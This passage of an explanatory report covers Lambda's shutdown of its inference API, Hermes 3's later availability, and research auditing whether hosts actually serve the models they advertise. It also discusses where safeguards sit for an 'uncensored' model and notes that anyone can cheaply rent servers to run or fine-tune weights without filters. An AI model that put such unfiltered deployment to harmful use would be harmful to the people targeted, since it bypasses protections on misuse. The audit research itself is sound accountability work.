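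Lambda does not appear to have offered a hosted model API since the closure. It still sells computing for inference, and advertised an 8.85% throughput gain on identical hardware in its *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Its company announcements from February to September 2026 cover finance, data centres, management and rented hardware, but none introduces a replacement for the API.

Lambda now recommends that customers who want open-weight models run them on GPUs rented from Lambda. Lambda's *GLM 5.2* estimates that serving the GLM 5.2 model at full quality takes more than a terabyte of GPU memory, well beyond the 640 GB of an eight-H100 server. It refers readers to instructions for deploying the model on Lambda's machines.

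*Build and buy* makes the commercial argument. In it, Lambda warns businesses that the provider of a closed model can restrict access to it, and writes that with open weights on their own rented machines "no one can pull the rug". Customers of Lambda's API had learned that an open-weight model on someone else's API carries much the same risk. Renting machines also starts at a far higher price. According to Lekhi, the minimum for one of Lambda's 1-Click Clusters in late 2025 was 16 GPUs for a week, or about $6,450 at the starting rate for H100s. That may suit a large company with steady traffic, but it doesn't help the small customers who complained in September 2025.

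### Hermes 3 after Lambda

Hermes 3 remained available after Lambda closed the service because Nous Research had published the weights. People who had already downloaded them kept their copies, and other hosts could continue to offer the model.

Hermes 3 405B remained available elsewhere for at least seven months after Lambda's service closed. On 1 May 2026, OpenRouter's *Nous: Hermes 3 405B Instruct* listed the paid version at $1 per million tokens for both input and output, 25% above Lambda's March 2025 price. Customers who had moved from Llama 3.1 405B to Hermes 3 on Lambda's advice could therefore keep the model by changing hosts.

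Demand was small by then. OpenRouter's customers were sending the model 58.9 million tokens a day and receiving 9.2 million. At $1 per million tokens, this traffic was worth about $68 a day to all the hosts together. One eight-H100 server would have cost $574 a day at Lambda's September 2025 rate, more than eight times as much. A host that paid close to that rate needed many customers outside OpenRouter to cover the cost.

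OpenRouter also listed a free version, which it says no provider has served since 2 November 2026, more than two years after the model's release. The paid version may also have become unavailable. On 24 November, OpenRouter listed it with no price or host, but without the unavailability notice it had put on the free version. Both listings still linked to the weights.

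## What hosts add to open-weight models and what they control

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, in which a developer makes parts of a model available, from access, which is people's ability to use them in practice. Access also requires hardware, money, technical skill and adequate documentation, so publishing a model's weights does not ensure that people can use it.

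### How much use passes through hosts

Hardware is the main obstacle to access for the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs for running Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 in FP8 and $300,000 in 16-bit format, excluding servers. At Lambda's March 2025 price, $200,000 would have bought 250 billion tokens. People could also use Lambda Chat without writing code.

The paper compares four models rather than hosts, so it has no data on Lambda. It lists the API price of Llama 3.1 405B as $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, several times what Lambda charged.

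The paper also helps explain why hosts set different limits on conversation length. A conversation with the 405B model at the maximum length of about 128,000 tokens uses 123 GB of memory on top of the weights. With the weights in FP8, the total is 528 GB, which fits on a server with 640 GB. A second conversation of that length would not fit unless the host compressed the stored conversation data too. Lambda's advertised limit was therefore feasible only if few customers used all of it at once.

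Routers offer some evidence of how much people use open-weight models through hosts. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter and found that open-weight models had reached about a third of the router's traffic by late 2025. All five researchers worked for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025, which includes the whole time Lambda's paid API was available. The study compares models, tasks, countries and prices but not hosts, so it gives no share for Lambda.

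The ten open-weight developers with the most traffic accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens over those 13 months, or about 86 billion a day. Lambda would have needed about 13 times that daily traffic to earn as much from its 405B models as from renting chips to Nvidia. DeepSeek's models accounted for 14.4 trillion of the tokens and Meta's Llama models for just under 4 trillion. Nine of the eleven models on Lambda's first price list were Llama models or built on them, so most of the list came from a family with a fairly small share of this market.

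Hermes 3 suited the main uses of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Role-play and storytelling made up more than half of that use, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and Lambda had advertised Hermes 3 for both. The figure comes from automatically classifying about 0.25% of prompts, starting in May 2025.

They also found that, across different models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Customers choosing between two hosts of the same model have much more reason to pick the cheaper one, so this figure may understate how much Lambda gained from low prices.

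Router data such as OpenRouter's records omit customers who called Lambda's API with a key from Lambda's website, people running Hermes 3 8B on a laptop, and companies running a model on rented GPUs. Asplund, in *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, interviewed a machine-learning leader whose company trained its models on Lambda's GPUs but preferred AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for inference because machines there were reliably available on demand. The company typically spent $50,000 to $100,000 a month on inference at AWS, and router data would not include that spending.

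The one-third figure therefore describes OpenRouter's customers. The worldwide share may be lower, because large companies with direct contracts may favour closed models, or higher, because every model people run on their own computers is open-weight.

### Whether a host serves the model it names

A customer of a hosted API sees only the text that comes back. The host could be running the published weights, a compressed copy or a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to check without the host's cooperation.

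The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the published weights. Because models choose each token partly at random, the answers vary even when nothing is wrong. The test therefore compares the two collections of answers as a whole. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token or character, then calculates:

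distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The tester repeats the calculation with both sets drawn from the reference model to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%.

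Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts in the summer of 2024, using the 8B and 70B sizes of Llama 3 and 3.1. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Together and DeepInfra, later Lambda's closest rival on price, passed the test for every model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

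Lambda was not among the nine hosts. The audit also did not check any host's 405B model against the published weights, even though customers could least easily run and check the 405B models themselves. It compared the hosts' versions only with one another, and found smaller differences than for the older Llama models. Agreement between hosts is some reassurance, but they could all have made the same change.

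Quantization explains some differences between endpoints but probably not the largest. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as Meta's model was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the simulations, the test detected a swapped model much more easily than a quantized one, which suggests that quantization usually changes the output less than a swap does. Perplexity's answers were also less varied. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, its endpoint gave the same publisher and year in all three printed samples, while Meta's weights gave different details each time. A lower randomness setting would produce that pattern.

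A host can also quantize a model without failing the test, so a pass is weak evidence that the host has changed nothing. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports similar limits for a simple text classifier applied to the 2024 audit's data. The classifier separated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 3 70B from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, but did about as well as guessing on the 8B model.

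Later research has focused on cheaper tests and on hosts that might cheat. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check that needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. It uses everyday questions chosen at the time of the audit, so a host cannot recognize the test and send only those prompts to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers services that resell access to other companies' models, including services that use a cheaper substitute for only some requests.

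Auditors have found such discrepancies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's versions. This is a worse problem than an undisclosed change of precision, but it is little evidence about Lambda, which ran open-weight models on its own machines and did not sell access to GPT-5.

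These papers appeared after Lambda had closed its API, and they still use the 2024 results in place of newer ones. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey published in November, cites the 11 of 31 endpoints as evidence that hosts don't always deliver what customers expect. It also notes that tests based on text need many queries. In tests based on the probabilities a model assigns to each token, small numerical differences between machines can look like tampering.

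Whether Lambda's use of FP8 counted as a fault depends on what its customers expected. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which tests an auditing method in the laboratory, treats FP8 as an attack when the customer is supposed to receive BF16. *Token Arena* (2026) penalizes hosts in its scoring for undisclosed changes, but not for a lower precision they disclose, for instance in the model's name.

Lambda met that standard more clearly for some models than for others. Its documentation listed Meta's largest model as "llama3.1-405b-instruct-fp8" but Nous's as just "hermes3-405b". Lambda had disclosed the FP8 version of Hermes 3 in its launch announcement, but a developer who saw only the model list could have missed this.

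Hermes 3 was so sensitive to its system prompt that a hidden one could have mattered more than the precision at which the model was served. A host could have changed the model's apparent character by inserting its own instructions, without changing the weights. There is no evidence that Lambda did this.

### Who supplies the safeguards

A host can also deliberately change what users receive by blocking some prompts or answers. This is directly relevant to Nous's case for Hermes 3. Teknium and colleagues argue that a language model can do very little by itself and gets its power to act from the systems people build around it. They conclude that guardrails belong in those systems, because putting them in the model can close off "potential lines of thinking" in advance.

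A good practical argument for this is that the developer of an app for crime novelists or nurses has more information about its users than the model does and can set suitable rules. A refusal trained into the model, by contrast, affects everyone, including people with harmless requests.

But guardrails in the surrounding system protect people only if someone builds them, and when Lambda offered Hermes 3 on a free public website, that system was Lambda's own site. Lambda advertised the model there as "uncensored", and its announcement mentions no filter or forbidden uses. Solaiman and colleagues list the cost of generating large amounts of text as a possible deterrent to misuse, and Lambda's free offer removed that cost.

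Lambda had terms of service. A customer who had read them asked in *User Generate Content*, a post on Lambda's forum, whether people could use Lambda Chat's output however they wanted. It is unclear from Lambda's launch announcement and its forum statements on API privacy whether Lambda banned particular uses of Hermes 3 or filtered the model's answers.

Lambda was clearer about records. Its staff confirmed in the Lambda forum discussion *Inference API Privacy* that the company did not keep API customers' data. This policy protected customers but left Lambda without past conversations to examine if someone reported abuse.

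The policy did not rule out filtering, because software can check a message and then discard it. VESSL, another host, keeps no prompts or answers by default but reserves the right to run automated content filters on them.

Nous now faces the same choice because it also runs an API and a chat site. It has put some safeguards into its contract, as its argument would suggest. Nous Research's *Terms of Service* forbid users to generate content that exploits minors, sexual images of people without their consent, or material that promotes terrorism. Nous can suspend accounts that break these rules, but the terms say it has no obligation to screen or monitor what customers submit.

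Nous Research's current terms protect customers' privacy much less than Lambda's did. Nous's terms allow it to train models on customers' data and pass the data to third parties, though customers can turn on a privacy mode that stops Nous from storing their prompts and answers for training.

A host's safeguards don't apply when people run the weights elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model running on someone's own hardware is difficult or impossible to monitor. Even for the 405B model, a person could have rented a suitable server from Lambda in September 2025 for about $24 an hour and run the model without any filter.

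Putting the safeguards in the model does not close this gap either, because anyone can fine-tune Meta's base models, as Nous did. At Lambda's September 2025 rate, the GPU time for the final 405B training run would have cost about $6,200. That figure excludes data preparation and earlier trials, but it is a small sum for a company or a well-funded criminal group.

Both kinds of safeguard therefore work mainly on people who use a model as provided. They are still useful, because many people who would try a harmful request on a free website would not rent a server to do it. For those users, the choice of host matters a lot with a model like Hermes 3, which has fewer safeguards of its own.

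### How contracts divide responsibility

Hosts commonly use their contracts to make customers responsible for how they use a model. Anyscale, one of the hosts in the 2024 audit, has a separate *Acceptable Use Policy for Generative AI*, which bars customers from using generative models for illegal or malicious activities. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for complying with AI laws, including the EU's AI Act. Such a clause divides responsibility between AWS and its customers, but it cannot cancel any duty that the law places on AWS itself.

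A model's developer may add its own conditions. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that a hosted model may come with its seller's licence as well as Amazon's terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers' contracts with hosts often restrict how people may use a model, but that it was unclear how far these contracts changed the developers' published policies. A customer may therefore be unable to tell which rules the host has agreed to enforce.

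### How long a hosted model lasts

A host can withdraw a model at any time unless its contract says otherwise. Nous Research reserves the right to end any part of its service without notice. Lambda's closure was not unusual in this market. According to Gao and colleagues, Anyscale withdrew its own serverless endpoints in August 2024, the month in which Lambda opened its free API.

Hosts that stay in business also drop models. DigitalOcean (2026) retired four open-weight models on 18 August, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, both of which Lambda once offered. Unlike Lambda at its closure, DigitalOcean kept its API running and named a replacement for each model. Customers could keep their accounts and most of their code, but they still had to test a different model.

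Some replacements were very different. DigitalOcean told users of Qwen3 32B to move to a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. In FP8, the old model's weights take up about 32 GB and fit on one H100, while the new model's weights need at least five H100s. A customer who later left DigitalOcean to run the recommended model privately would find it much harder than running the old one.

The replacement for Llama 3.3 70B was Llama 4 Maverick, which Lambda had also hosted. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Maverick had failed to build a core of loyal users on OpenRouter. This gives customers a reason to compare it with other models before they switch, though it may still suit some purposes.

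New hosts continue to enter the market, though they have little reason to bring back old models. In November 2026, the German company Hetzner was advertising a new service in *AI Inference API hosted in the EU*. Much as Lambda had, Hetzner offered per-token prices and promised not to store conversations. Its price list had four models, none from the Llama or Hermes families.
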